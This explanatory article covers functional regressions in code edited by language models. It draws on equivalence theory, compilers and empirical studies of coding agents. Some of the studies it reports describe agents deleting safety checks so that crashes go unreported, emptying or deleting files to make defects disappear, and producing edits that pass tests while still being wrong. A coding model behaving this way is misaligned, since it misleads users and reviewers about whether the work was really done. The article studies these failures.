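# Functional regressions in code edited by language models: why code that compiles can still be wrong

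## What does it mean for a code edit to preserve behaviour?

Large language models now write and change a great deal of software. Much of that work is editing code that already runs, to fix a fault, add a feature, tidy the structure or make it faster. The model often works as a *coding agent*, which reads and edits a code base and runs commands in a loop until it submits a change. Whatever the request, most of the program should still work as it did before. A *functional regression* is behaviour that was correct before an edit and is wrong after it.

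Such regressions are easy to miss because the edited code is usually valid. It can even be tidy and idiomatic but compute something different from the original. Identifying exactly what went wrong requires a definition of "the same behaviour", which the tools that accept or reject code do not provide.

### What parsers, type checkers and compilers check

A *parser* reads a program's text and checks that it follows the language's grammar, for example that every bracket closes and every keyword appears where the grammar allows it. The Python documentation's *Errors and Exceptions* gives the example of a `while` line with a missing colon, where the parser reports the line and the place it detected the error. A *type checker* checks that operations receive the right kinds of value, for example that the program doesn't add a number to a list. A *compiler* translates the program into another form,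 usually machine code. In the process, it parses the text, looks up the names and, in languages such as C or Java, checks the types.

Each of these tools takes a single program as its input, so it can't compare the new version with the old one. Types narrow the possible behaviours a little, but a function that sorts a list of integers, one that reverses it and one that returns an empty list all have the same type. A model could replace any of them with another and the type checker would accept the result.

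In Python and PHP, the tools check even less before the program runs. Python looks up a function's name only when it executes the line that calls it, so a misspelt name in a rarely used branch can go unnoticed for months. PHP has a command-line option that checks a file's syntax, but according to the PHP documentation's *Command line options*, it does not find errors that require executing the code, such as calls to undefined functions. PHP also raises errors for some grammatical code when it loads a file, for instance when a class has two methods with the same name. phpFashion's *Compilation Errors in PHP* counts about two hundred such errors.

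### Equivalence on a domain

Call the old program P, the new one P′, and the set of inputs that matter D, the *domain*. The two programs are *functionally equivalent* on D if

for every x in D, P′(x) = P(x).

An edit is *behaviour-preserving* if the programs before and after it satisfy this relation on every permitted input. Anyone who uses the formula must decide which inputs belong to D and what P(x) includes.

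P(x) has to cover everything about a run that an observer outside the program can see, which depends on who the observer is. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (Gheyi, Melo and colleagues, 2026) takes the standpoint of client code, meaning other code that calls the program through its public interface. By its definition, behaviour stays the same if identical client code, run against both versions, gets the same return values, printed output, exceptions and externally visible changes of state. These changes of state are *side effects*, such as writing a file to disk or deleting a row from a database.

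Some other properties are harder to classify as part of a program's behaviour. The order of elements in a result matters to a caller that reads the first one, but not to a caller that only counts them. Numerical precision is also difficult, because floating-point arithmetic rounds and regrouping a sum can change its result: (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Comparing the original program P with the edited program P′ then requires a tolerance, |P′(x) − P(x)| ≤ ε, instead of strict equality, and someone has to justify the choice of ε.

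An edit can usually change running time and still preserve behaviour, since speeding code up is a legitimate reason to edit it. Cryptographic code is an exception, as Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, an essay from a software security company, explains. It has to take the same time on all inputs, because an attacker can otherwise use the timing differences to work out a password.

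A *contract* states what callers of a piece of code may rely on: the permitted inputs and the results, errors and side effects they produce. Charalambous, Menezes and colleagues (2026) use a formal version in *Partial Contracts Suffice*. It has three parts: a condition the inputs must meet, a condition the outputs will meet if they do, and a list of the memory locations the function may modify. They note that people almost never write such contracts by hand, even for safety-critical code.

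For most code, the contract is set by documentation, tests and habit, and callers come to rely on behaviour that nobody promised. Hyrum's law, which *Lightweight Syntactic API Usage Analysis with UCov* (2024) quotes, holds that once an interface has enough users, somebody will depend on every observable behaviour. The law describes what users do, but it doesn't determine which of their dependencies a programmer has to preserve. Preserving all of them would rule out nearly every edit, even rewording an error message.

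### An example: removing duplicates from a list

This Python function removes duplicates by appending each item that it has not yet seen:

```python
def dedupe(xs):
    out = []
    for x in xs:
        if x not in out:
            out.append(x)
    return out
```

The function is slow on long lists because `x not in out` scans every element already kept. Suppose a model is asked for a faster version and replaces the body with `return list(set(xs))`. A set holds each element only once, so this removes the duplicates. The line is a standard idiom, and Dominik V. pointed out in a report to the Python developers that Python's FAQ ends its advice on removing duplicates with it. In the timings in *Remove Duplicates From a List*, converting to a set took 11 milliseconds and a loop took 634.

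The new version parses, runs, and passes a test that `[1, 1, 2]` gives `[1, 2]`, but it turns `[3, 1, 2]` into `[1, 2, 3]`. According to the Python documentation, sets "do not record element position or order of insertion". CPython, the standard implementation, places small integers in a set's internal table by their value, so they often come out in ascending order, as if sorted deliberately. But the set doesn't sort them, and `[1, 8]` comes back as `[8, 1]`. With strings, the order can differ from one run to the next.

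A second attempt, `return list(dict.fromkeys(xs))`, uses the items as the keys of a dictionary, Python's lookup table. Dictionaries keep insertion order, so `[3, 1, 2]` comes back unchanged. However, set elements and dictionary keys must be *hashable*, meaning that Python can compute a fixed number from each one to store it under. Lists are not hashable, so the new version raises an error on a list of lists, where the loop worked.

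| Input | Original loop | `list(set(xs))` | `list(dict.fromkeys(xs))` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `[1, 1, 2]` | `[1, 2]` | `[1, 2]` | `[1, 2]` |
| `[3, 1, 2]` | `[3, 1, 2]` | `[1, 2, 3]` | `[3, 1, 2]` |
| `[[1], [1]]` | `[[1]]` | TypeError | TypeError |

Whether the second attempt is a regression depends on D. It preserves behaviour if callers pass only lists of numbers or strings, but it breaks any caller that passes nested lists. Even the first attempt is harmless under a loose enough contract. For example, a well-known recipe on ActiveState, a code-sharing site, specifies only that its function returns "some permutation" of the distinct elements, so changing the order does not break callers that rely only on that specification.

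The same recipe tries its fastest method first and falls back on slower ones when Python raises an error. A model might copy that plan by trying `dict.fromkeys` and running the old loop if it gets a TypeError. This works for ordinary lists, including nested ones. But the old loop also accepted *iterators*, objects that yield each item only once. Given an iterator over 1, `[2]` and 3, the failed first try uses up two items, and the fallback returns only `[3]`.

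Domains also change with the version of the language. Python dictionaries were originally unordered. LWN, a free-software news site, reports that a new implementation in Python 3.6 kept insertion order as a side effect. The language has guaranteed that order since version 3.7. On an older version of Python, the objection to the first attempt would also apply to the second.

### Edits that should change nothing, and edits that should change one thing

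*Refactoring* means restructuring code without intending to change its behaviour. The refactored program must behave the same as the original on every permitted input. This requirement is demanding, but easy to satisfy if it is the only one. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) points out that leaving the program untouched may preserve its behaviour and still fail to perform the task.

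A bug fix or new feature has to change behaviour, so requiring the new version to match the old one everywhere would rule out every successful fix. Charalambous and colleagues rank notions of equivalence by strictness. *Full equivalence* requires both versions to terminate on the same inputs and return the same outputs, old bugs included. *Partial equivalence* requires agreement only on inputs where the old version terminates. *Conditional equivalence* requires agreement only where the old version already had a chosen property, which marks the behaviour worth keeping. The new version may differ elsewhere, which leaves room for the repair.

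Some fixes change part of the output for every input. In one example, a C function called `shrink` should trim two units from both the width and the height of a box, but the old version trims only the width. The fix changes the height of every box, so a comparison of complete outputs would flag the fix itself as a difference. Another function, `usable_width`, calls `shrink` and reads only the width, so the fix changes nothing for that caller. The useful comparison covers the part of the output that the caller reads and that the fix was not supposed to change.

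A functional regression is a difference in behaviour outside the intended change, at a point where the old program was right. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a test of coding agents, uses the word for cases where the agent implements the request but breaks behaviour it was not asked to change. Human programmers do this too. Charalambous and colleagues cite a finding that between 14.8% and 24.4% of post-release fixes in major operating systems were incorrect.

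### What tests decide

Programmers check edits mostly by running tests. A test runs the program on an input and uses a *test oracle* to check whether the output is right. For `dedupe`, the oracle can simply compare the output with the expected list `[1, 2]`. For a pure refactoring, the old program can serve as the oracle, since its output on any permitted input is correct by definition.

Research on coding agents sorts tests by how their results change across an edit. The labels come from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from 12 open-source Python projects, each paired with the change that the project's developers made to solve it. As OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains, a *fail-to-pass test* fails before the developers' change and passes after it, so it checks whether the requested change works. A *pass-to-pass test* passes both before and after, so it checks that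 unrelated behaviour still works. *StatePortal* (2026) stresses that a test's label depends on the two versions being compared, and that assigning it requires running the test on both. In SWE-bench, both kinds are *hidden tests*, which grade the edit and which the model never sees.

Suppose a model is asked to make `dedupe` return an empty list when it receives `None`, Python's marker for a missing value. The original function fails a test for this because Python cannot loop over `None`, so the test is fail-to-pass. The old test on `[1, 1, 2]` is pass-to-pass. The model adds the check for `None` but also replaces the loop with `list(set(xs))`. Both tests pass, but the function no longer guarantees that items stay in their original order. Measures such as *coverage*, the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests execute, do not reveal this regression, because the two tests execute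 every line of the new function.

Tests can also reject a correct edit. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of its models had not solved consistently. Reviewers found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description for 59.4% of them. One set of tests imported a helper function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem description never mentioned, so a correct solution that gave its helper another name failed. Tests approximate a contract and can differ from it, so test results alone neither prove nor rule out a regression.

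### Why no program can decide equivalence in general

No tool can take any old and new version of a program and always determine correctly whether they are equivalent. This follows from a theorem in Henry Gordon Rice's 1951 doctoral dissertation, which proved that no algorithm can decide any non-trivial semantic property of programs. A property is *semantic* if it depends only on what a program does when it runs, and *non-trivial* if some programs have it and others lack it. Being equivalent to a given program is such a property.

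The argument for equivalence is short. Take any program `a` and any input `i`, and write a new function around them:

```python
def t(n):
    a(i)
    return n * n
```

If `a` halts on `i`, `t` returns the same value as a function that returns `n * n`, for every `n`. If `a` runs forever on `i`, `t` never returns. So `t` is equivalent to the squaring function exactly when `a` halts on `i`, and we could use a perfect equivalence checker to determine whether any program halts on any input. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm solves it.

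The theorem rules out only a single method that works for all pairs of programs in a general-purpose language. In a restricted language whose programs always terminate and have finitely many inputs, equivalence can be decided by running both programs on every input, but this can take too long. A function of one 32-bit integer has about 4.3 billion inputs, which a computer can run through quickly. A function of two has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, which would take about 585 years at a billion runs a second. Bounded checks for ordinary languages limit what they cover in a similar way. They check all inputs up to a certain size, or all runs up to a certain number of loop iterations, and leave the rest unchecked.

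Particular pairs can also be proved equivalent, often easily. The original `dedupe` and the `dict.fromkeys` version agree on every list of strings. Both start with nothing kept. If both have kept the same items in the same order so far, the next item is either in both, and neither changes, or in neither, and both add it at the end. By induction, they still agree at the end of the list. *Regression verification of unbalanced recursive functions with multiple calls (long version)* (2022) describes a branch of research built on this sort of case, which uses a program's older version in place of a written specification. The problem remains undecidable, but researchers believe it is easier in practice when the two programs are closely related, as they are after most edits.

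A checker that must answer in finite time will sometimes fail to prove that two equivalent programs are equivalent. Leroy (2009), in *A formally verified compiler back-end*, concludes that tools that check a compiler's output must reject whatever they cannot establish. Rejection by such a tool is therefore weak evidence of a fault. By contrast, a single discrepancy in testing disproves equivalence, but no number of matching results on a finite set of inputs proves it.

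Faster checks examine only the program's text. *REFINE* (2026) had several language models refactor code, then checked whether features such as public method signatures and exception handling remained. Between 81.8% and 90.0% of the results passed all of these checks, depending on the model. According to the paper, passing does not prove equivalence. All three versions of `dedupe`, for example, have the same signature.

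### Compilers and language models compared

A compiler's one job is to rewrite a program without changing what it means, and if it fails, the compiler has a bug. Trail of Bits therefore rejects the analogy between language models and compilers. People who expect developers to stop reading code sometimes draw this analogy, arguing that programmers may now give up C and Python as they once gave up writing machine code by hand.

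Leroy formalised this requirement for CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness. Every behaviour of the compiled code must be a possible behaviour of the source. The compiled code need not keep all of the source's possible behaviours, because C allows several orders of evaluation within an expression and a compiler may choose one of them. The requirement applies in full only to source programs that never "go wrong", Leroy's term for executing an operation that the language leaves undefined. If a program divides by zero and never uses the result, the compiler may delete the division, and the compiled program then runs where the source would have failed. *Formally Verified Native Code Generation in an Effectful JIT* (2022) describes this as allowing the compiled code to improve on the source, though the compiled code must still reproduce whatever the source did up to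 the point of failure.

A verified compiler may also report an error instead of producing code that meets the requirement. Leroy observes that a compiler that rejected every program would therefore count as verified, although it would be useless. Most compilers have no such proof, and Leroy acknowledges that they sometimes silently generate incorrect code from a correct program. The refactoring commands in programmers' editors, which follow hand-written rules, can also produce incorrect code. Gheyi and colleagues collected 226 reported bugs in three widely used Java tools. In 185 of them the refactored program no longer compiled, and in the other 41 it compiled but behaved differently. One tool moved the array access `x[0]` out of a conditional and into the arguments of a new method. Java evaluates arguments before it calls a method, so a program that used to print "ok" now read from an empty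 array and crashed. The collection contains only faulty refactorings, so it gives no failure rate, but it shows that even tools built to preserve behaviour miss cases. Somebody can reproduce each of these defects and repair the rules.

A language model has no such rules to repair. It generates text that is likely given its training and the request, and no step in that process compares the new program's behaviour with the old one's. The lack of any guarantee that behaviour is preserved seems a bigger problem than non-determinism, which Trail of Bits emphasises and which means that a model may answer the same request differently each time. A deterministic model could still return the same wrong edit every time.

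Trail of Bits asked three leading models of the time, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, to translate a C function that returns `n + 1` into Python. All three wrote `return n + 1`. In C, adding one to the largest integer is undefined, so the result might wrap around to a negative number or the program might crash. In Python, the result is just a larger number. Trail of Bits counts this as a change of meaning that no model flagged. Leroy's standard is more lenient, because it allows the translation any behaviour on an input where the C program's behaviour is undefined. The change does harm only if the original developer had checked what a particular compiler did on overflow and relied on it elsewhere, which the function itself doesn't show.

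In a second case from the same essay, the edit broke working code. A developer ran Vendetect, a Trail of Bits tool that detects copied source code, and it crashed. Claude attributed the crash to a recursive function, one that calls itself, because deep recursion can exhaust Python's memory for nested calls. It rewrote the function as a loop, which stopped the crash, but the tool no longer produced any output and the unit tests failed. The actual cause was a pair of files in the developer's repository whose names differed only in capitalisation, which the Mac's file system treats as one name. Vendetect's inputs never made the function call itself more than a few times, so the rewrite broke the function within D to prevent deep recursion that occurred only outside D.

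## What do wrong edits that compile look like?

Wrong edits that compile can reorder results, as the first faster version of `dedupe` did. They can also change how a function handles extreme inputs, how it reports failure, which variables share data, or what other files can rely on. Some of these edits break behaviour that worked, while others only fail to make the requested change. Studies of model-written code often count both kinds together.

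### Changes within one function

Some edits go wrong only on extreme or empty inputs. Suppose a model tidies a function that returns the last `n` items of a list:

```python
# before
return xs[len(xs) - n:]
# after
return xs[-n:]
```

The new line uses a negative index, which in Python counts from the end of the list. Both lines give the same result for every `n` from 1 to the length of the list. If `n` is 0, the old line returns an empty list but the new one returns the entire list, because `-0` is 0, so the slice starts at the first item.

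*Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) classifies wrong repairs by language models, and one of its classes is *incorrect boundary checks*. These patches change the right place and follow roughly the right idea, but their condition covers too many cases or too few. Another patch in the study passes all the developers' tests but is still wrong. It adds a special case for an empty data series and otherwise relies on the old copying method.

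An edit can also change how a function reports failure. Mahmud, Khondaker and colleagues (2026), in *When Modernization Breaks Working Code*, had models modernise old PHP files from WordPress, the website software. One method in these files compares two texts, and it returned an error object if the caller asked for an unsupported mode. Gemini 2.5 Pro made it throw an exception instead. In simplified form:

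```php
// before
return PEAR::raiseError('unsupported mode');
// after
throw new InvalidArgumentException('unsupported mode');
```

Exceptions are the more modern style, but an edit that throws one instead of returning an error value interrupts existing callers before they can check for that value. An edit can also hide an error from the caller. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026), a test of agents on operating-system kernel crashes, describes patches that set a variable to a valid value where they should return an error code. These patches stop the crash, but the caller continues as if nothing had failed.

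Faults in shared data are harder to spot. Two variables are *aliases* if they refer to the same object, so that a change made through one is visible through the other. An edit can create aliases where the original had separate objects:

```python
# before
grid = [[0] * 3 for _ in range(2)]
# after
grid = [[0] * 3] * 2
```

Both lines build two rows of three zeros, and the two grids compare equal in Python. But the new line puts the same row into the grid twice, so setting `grid[0][0] = 1` also changes `grid[1][0]`. The fault has no effect until later code, which may be in another function, writes to the grid. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) includes this fault in its catalogue of bugs, along with replacing a deep copy, which duplicates nested objects, with a shallow copy, which shares them. The catalogue doesn't measure how often models introduce either fault.

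A change of type can be hard to see because the values print the same. Some of the modernised PHP code returns the number `123` where the original returned the string `'123'`, which Mahmud and colleagues count as a regression. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) reach the opposite verdict on a similar case in *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues*, which examines 243 failed attempts by Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 at problems from SWE-bench Verified. In one attempt, Claude stored the maximum length of a form field in Django, a web framework, as text, and the patch failed a test that required a number. Jiang and colleagues consider the patch correct because both versions produce the same HTML. Whether such a change matters depends on what uses the value. This one makes no difference to a browser, but it can affect Python code that compares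 the stored length with a number.

Another of their cases concerns astropy, an astronomy library that converted low-precision numbers to a higher precision when it should have left them alone. Claude and the library's developers wrote different conditions for the conversion:

```python
# Claude's patch
if kind not in 'fc':    # convert to float
# the developers' patch
if kind in 'iu':        # convert to float
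```

The letters are codes for types: `f` for floating-point numbers, `c` for complex numbers, `i` and `u` for integers. Both conditions leave the low-precision numbers unchanged, but Claude's also converts arrays of true and false values (`b`), which broke a test that had passed before.

Adding brackets to an expression can change a type. *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (2025), a study of 200 regressions, includes one in which a human developer put brackets around part of a JavaScript expression. In JavaScript, `"" + 1 + 2` gives the text `"12"`, because adding a number to text joins them, while `"" + (1 + 2)` gives `"3"`.

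### Deleted code and partial fixes

Models also delete code that has nothing to do with the task. Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, gave GPT-4o the job of adding support for escaped backslashes to packcc, a program that generates parsers. The model removed three unrelated branches:

```c
/* before */
case 'x':  /* ... */
case 'u':  /* ... */
case '\n': /* ... */
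case '\r': /* ... */
default: str[j++] = '\\'; str[j++] = str[i];

/* after */
case 'x':  /* ... */
default: str[j++] = '\\'; str[j++] = str[i];
```

C sends any value without its own `case` to `default`, so the edited program still compiles. It copies `\u`, which should introduce a Unicode character, into the string as a backslash and a letter. The project's tests caught this mistake. *SWE-Refactor* (2026) reports that a workflow built on GPT-4o-mini produced some refactorings that left methods empty but still compiled and passed the tests.

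Deleting a safety check can look like a repair because the error message disappears. Some kernel patches in *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* return early, so the kernel never reaches the check that reported the crash, but the cause of the crash remains.

Newer models delete code too. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) planted 31 defects in 25 *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to a project, and asked agents to review and repair them. Most of the defects broke project rules, such as a ban on console output in certain code. Claude Fable 5.1, working alone, removed the defect in 100 of 125 runs. In 44 of those, it deleted or emptied a file that the pull request had added, or undid a renaming that was the point of the change. All 100 would pass as successes if we counted only the remaining defects. The agents could not compile or run anything, which may have made them more likely to delete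 code. Wynter's company sells a checker that the study also evaluates, but these runs did not use it.

A *partial fix* handles only some of the places or cases that need changing. In Chong and colleagues' study, GPT-4o had to stop a memory leak in libhl, a library of data structures. The function failed to release memory at two points, and the model repaired one of them:

```c
if (!prev) {
    release_ref(/* ... */);      /* added by GPT-4o */
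    destroy_entry(entry);
    return -1;
}
/* ... */
if (/* the list has changed */) {
                                 /* still needs release_ref */
    prev = help_insert(prev, next);
```

The remaining leak was there before the edit, so this is an incomplete repair and not a functional regression. But a partial fix can still make matters worse by moving a failure to a later step. Jiang and colleagues describe a patch by Claude that lets astropy write tables with extra header rows. Claude did not change the reading code, which treats the extra rows as data and crashes. Before the edit, astropy could not write such a table. Now the user discovers the problem only when trying to open the file.

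### Contracts between files

If the two halves of a contract are in different files, a model can edit one without looking at the other. For example, it might rename a field in the code that produces a record:

```python
# api.py, before
return {"username": name}
# api.py, after
return {"user_name": name}
# page.py, unchanged
print(user["username"])      # now raises KeyError
```

Each file is valid Python on its own. Jiang and colleagues found a similar omission in a change to Django that had to add a parameter to every type of database constraint. The models updated the base class and nearby classes but missed one in a separate folder for the PostgreSQL database. Their patches work with Django's default database settings but fail in some PostgreSQL projects.

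In *The Patchwork Problem in LLM-Generated Code*, Mothukuri and Parizi (2026) use *patchwork problem* to describe changes that look valid individually but do not fit the rest of the project. They had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, produce 336 changes for 60 tasks from ten open-source Python and TypeScript projects. Their detectors compared each change with the project's imports, function signatures, configuration and other files, and found 67 failures in 42 of the changes. They then ran the detectors on 43 public repositories of AI-generated code. The table lists their eight categories.

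| Category | Example | In 336 changes | In 43 repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource coherence | A missing file, or a path through a function that returns nothing | 29 | 270 |
| Cross-file contracts | A field with different names in two files | 18 | 5 |
| Build and configuration | A setting that no configuration file declares | 12 | 148 |
| Dependency hallucination | An undeclared or non-existent package | 3 | 474 |
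| Phantom internal API | A call to a project function with the wrong arguments | 3 | 177 |
| Symbol resolution | An imported name that the project does not define | 2 | 62 |
| Control flow | Code after a `return`, which can never run | 0 | 16 |
| Security structure | A web address without the login check its neighbours have | 0 | 0 |

One of the public repositories, a web application called hypertropher-app, contains an example of the configuration category. Its code reads four *environment variables* (settings that the system supplies when a program starts), including a key for Google Maps, but no configuration file in the repository declares them. TypeScript's type checker accepts the code because code can read an environment variable of any name, and a missing one has the value `undefined`.

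Mothukuri and Parizi conclude that all four will be undefined when the application runs. Their conclusion assumes that the repository contains the whole configuration. Developers commonly keep secret keys out of public repositories and set them on the server, and in that case the application would work. The count of 474 package failures may also include false alarms. The detector assumes that a Python package has the same name in the code as in the public package registry, but PyYAML, for example, is imported as `yaml`.

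Type checkers caught two of the 67 failures in the controlled experiment, and tests, security scanners and simple pattern rules caught none. The other 65 (97%) got past every ordinary check. But the 67 include only failures found by Mothukuri and Parizi's own detectors, several of which they designed for problems that ordinary tools overlook. So although such failures can get past ordinary checks, the 97% miss rate can't be generalized to all faults in generated code.

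### What happened to 212 changes in C projects

Chong and colleagues looked at faults of every kind. They used 212 past changes from eight open-source C projects, including the video software FFmpeg and the encryption library wolfSSL. Of these, 187 were bug fixes, with a median size of four lines, and 25 were small new features. GPT-4o and two smaller models, Ministral3 and Qwen3-Coder, were each given the affected file and the original developer's description of the change. Each model had one attempt at each change and received no feedback.

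The researchers could run the project's test suite for 157 of the changes. GPT-4o's code failed to compile or could not run the tests in 14 of those cases, Ministral3's in 40 and Qwen3-Coder's in 59. Even when given the whole file, the models often used functions or variables that did not exist.

The researchers also ran the Clang static analyser, which looks for likely faults without executing the code. It reported 159 issues in GPT-4o's changes and 61 in the developers', but 71 of the 159 were undeclared names and other syntax or semantic errors, most of which a compiler would report anyway. Among the rest, GPT-4o's changes had fewer warnings than the developers' about using null pointers (18 against 23) and more about unsafe conversions between types (64 against 34). One line of model-written code with such a conversion, `*dst++ = replacements[i]`, puts the address of a piece of text where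 a single character belongs. C compilers have traditionally accepted this with a warning.

Among the changes that the researchers could test, GPT-4o's passed in 86.7% of cases, Qwen3-Coder's in 78.6% and Ministral3's in 71.8%. Two doctoral students then inspected all the changes by hand and judged far fewer of them correct. Their verdicts on GPT-4o's 212 attempts were:

| Verdict | Attempts |
|---|---|
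| Correct | 69 |
| Wrong solution | 76 |
| Does not compile because of undeclared names | 29 |
| No change made | 15 |
| Partial fix | 14 |
| Deleted unrelated code | 9 |

The gap between tests and inspection was widest for FFmpeg. GPT-4o's changes passed all 56 FFmpeg test runs, but the inspectors judged only 10 of its 75 FFmpeg changes correct, so at least 46 of the changes that passed were wrong. Chong and colleagues explain that the original fixes often came without a new test, so the test suite didn't check whether the bug was gone.

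Most of these failures are not functional regressions. A model that changes nothing leaves the old bug in place but breaks nothing. Only the nine attempts that deleted unrelated code are clearly regressions, though some of the 76 wrong solutions may also have broken something. The low success rate is therefore mainly evidence of whether these models could do the task, and much weaker evidence of how often they damage working code.

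### Modernising PHP, and how subtle the failures are

Mahmud and colleagues directly measured damage to working code. They chose 100 files from WordPress 4.0, released in 2014, and asked five models to update each one to PHP 8.3 standards. They told the models to preserve inputs, outputs, side effects and compatibility with callers. Each model saw one file at a time, without the rest of the project, and the researchers kept its first complete answer.

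To judge the results, they wrote 630 hidden checks before looking at any model's output. They ran the same checks on the unchanged files and on the output of Rector, a modernisation tool that applies hand-written rules.

| Version | Files passing every check | Working files broken | Failing files fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged originals | 83 | 0 | 0 |
| Rector | 82 | 7 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59 | 32 | 8 |
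| GPT-5 Codex | 58 | 33 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55 | 38 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 40 | 7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33 | 51 | 1 |

Every model left fewer working files than it started with. Most of the damage here was obvious, whereas discussions of model-written code tend to stress errors that only an unusual input reveals. For each model, between 66% and 81% of the regressed checks (those that passed on the original and failed on the edited version) were in files that failed to load or crashed on a tested path.

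Many of these files contained a type declaration that PHP does not allow. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 added a return type to a method called `query`. In outline:

```php
class IXR_Client {
    function query(): bool { /* ... */ }   // ": bool" added
}
class IXR_ClientMulticall extends IXR_Client {
    function query() { /* ... */ }         // unchanged
}
```

The second class is a *subclass* of the first, so it inherits the first class's methods and can *override* them (replace them with its own versions). Code written for an `IXR_Client` may receive an `IXR_ClientMulticall` instead, so if the parent's `query` declares that it returns true or false, the override must declare the same. Without that return type, PHP fails to load the file, and everything else in it becomes unavailable too. Both classes were in the file Claude was editing, so it could have avoided the error without seeing the rest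 of WordPress. Rector made similar mistakes in 2 files, and each model made them in between 7 and 11 files.

Counting failed checks exaggerates the share of such crude errors, because a file that does not load fails all its checks. Files that PHP could not load make up between 29% and 51% of regressed files, depending on the model. Mahmud and colleagues also restored the original wherever PHP's syntax check rejected the edited file. This recovered between 8 and 15 files per model, but even the best model still had 14 fewer working files than the unchanged code. The files that account for this gap pass the syntax check but fail when they run.

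Two other studies found many crude failures. *RefactorAssist* (Cordeiro, Noei and Zou, 2026) examined 300 Java refactorings that had failed their tests, all written by StarCoder2, an older open model. Inconsistent renaming caused 15.3% of the failures, incomplete code 11.3%, syntax errors 9.7% and unhandled edge cases 9%. A simple program that restored missing imports, added missing brackets and corrected obvious type mismatches raised the share of all refactorings that passed from 68.4% to 80.3%. In *LLVM-Bench* (2026), which tests models on problems in the LLVM compiler project, only 0.53% of the incorrect patches applied cleanly, compiled and changed the right lines but failed the tests.

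All three studies can count only the failures that a tool or test detected. Many of these were crude, but we don't know how many subtle failures went unnoticed. The models in the PHP study also date from 2025 or earlier and could not run their code. A coding agent that loaded each file once would have seen most of the fatal errors.

Most of the damage was also in files that needed no changes. Only 26 of the 100 files contained anything that PHP 8.3 required a programmer to change. All but one of the other 74 already passed every check. The models each broke between 26 and 44 of those 73 files, while Rector broke 6.

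## Why do models change behaviour they were not asked to change?

The models in the PHP study broke dozens of working files that needed no change. Researchers have suggested several reasons. A model may follow patterns from its training instead of the code it was given, or it may lack information about what callers rely on. It may misidentify correct code as faulty. Its training may also have rewarded passing tests regardless of how much of the program it rewrote. The evidence is uneven, and much of it comes from small models or from tasks other than editing.

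### Habits from training code

A language model learns from a large amount of code in which the same idioms recur. If a program departs from the usual pattern in one detail, the model may write the usual version anyway. For example, it might replace the loop in `dedupe` with `list(set(xs))` because that line often appears in code that removes duplicates. Ordinary programs are a poor test of this explanation because the usual reading of a piece of code is normally also correct.

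Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, avoided this problem by changing the language. Their task, PrEx, gives a model the grammar and formal rules of a small C-like language, followed by a program. The model has to predict whether the program will run to the end or stop with an error and, if it stops, which rule the program breaks. They made five faulty copies of each of 491 valid programs, with errors such as a division by zero or a `break` outside a loop.

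They then altered the language in two ways. In one version, familiar symbols swapped meanings, so `+` meant subtraction and `*` meant division, which made `3045 * 0` a division by zero. In the other, unfamiliar symbols replaced the operators and keywords, such as ★ for addition. The prompt always included the full rules of the altered language. The table gives the accuracy of the three strongest models on short programs written by people, with the rules written in one of the study's two notations.

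| Model | Ordinary symbols | Swapped meanings | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 99% | 77% | 98% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 99% | 79% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 99% | 81% | 72% |

DeepSeek-Qwen applied the rules almost perfectly to new symbols with no link to arithmetic, but its score fell 22 points when ordinary symbols had new meanings, apparently because the old meanings interfered. Divisions by zero make up a sixth of the programs, so missing all of them in the swapped language would by itself lower a model's score by about 17 points. Qwen2.5-Coder did worst with the new symbols, which looks more like dependence on familiar notation. Longer programs were harder in both the ordinary and swapped languages. On machine-generated programs with a median of 786 lines, DeepSeek-Qwen scored 89% with ordinary symbols and 58% with swapped ones.

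Familiar patterns can override explicit rules, at least in open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, the only kind the study tested. The evidence about regressions is indirect because the models judged programs rather than editing them. Some of their errors were also minor, such as naming the right fault but citing the wrong rule number.

### Contracts the model does not know

A model can read a function correctly and still break it if the contract depends on code elsewhere. *PRAXIS* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a question-answering system that searches stored passages for relevant text. The system converts passages and questions into lists of numbers and compares them. It puts each question into a fixed template first, so the passages need the same template, but this requirement is not documented in the project. A coding agent wrote a set-up function that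 left the template out. The function ran without an error but made the search results worse. It also failed to register its language model in a shared list, so later stages silently fell back on a default model.

The agent in this study, running DeepSeek-V3.2, passed the tests on only 19.1% of such tasks. Supplying the source code of everything the correct solution depends on raised the pass rate by about a fifth, to roughly 23%. That code covers what the new function calls, but both unwritten rules concern other code that works alongside the function. The agent had access to every file and never looked for either rule. These tasks involved writing new functions. An agent editing the finished function would see the template there, although it might not see why the template matters.

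Agents drop rules even when they are visible in the old code. *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that carried over explicit validations but lost conditions inside database queries, such as `IdCor > 0`, and an optional parameter that excludes energy from the list of consumption types. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports, from manual inspection, that agents often misread the code they depend on or act before reading it. The agents made unintended changes to function bodies in up to 59% of cases, but in nearly every setting they changed a function's signature, the part of its contract written down next to the code, in fewer than 5%.

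Agents can also stop too early. In one repair from *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a program had to treat two kinds of text data consistently wherever it compared them. The agents changed only the code where the data enters the program. The original test still failed, and tests that had passed began to fail.

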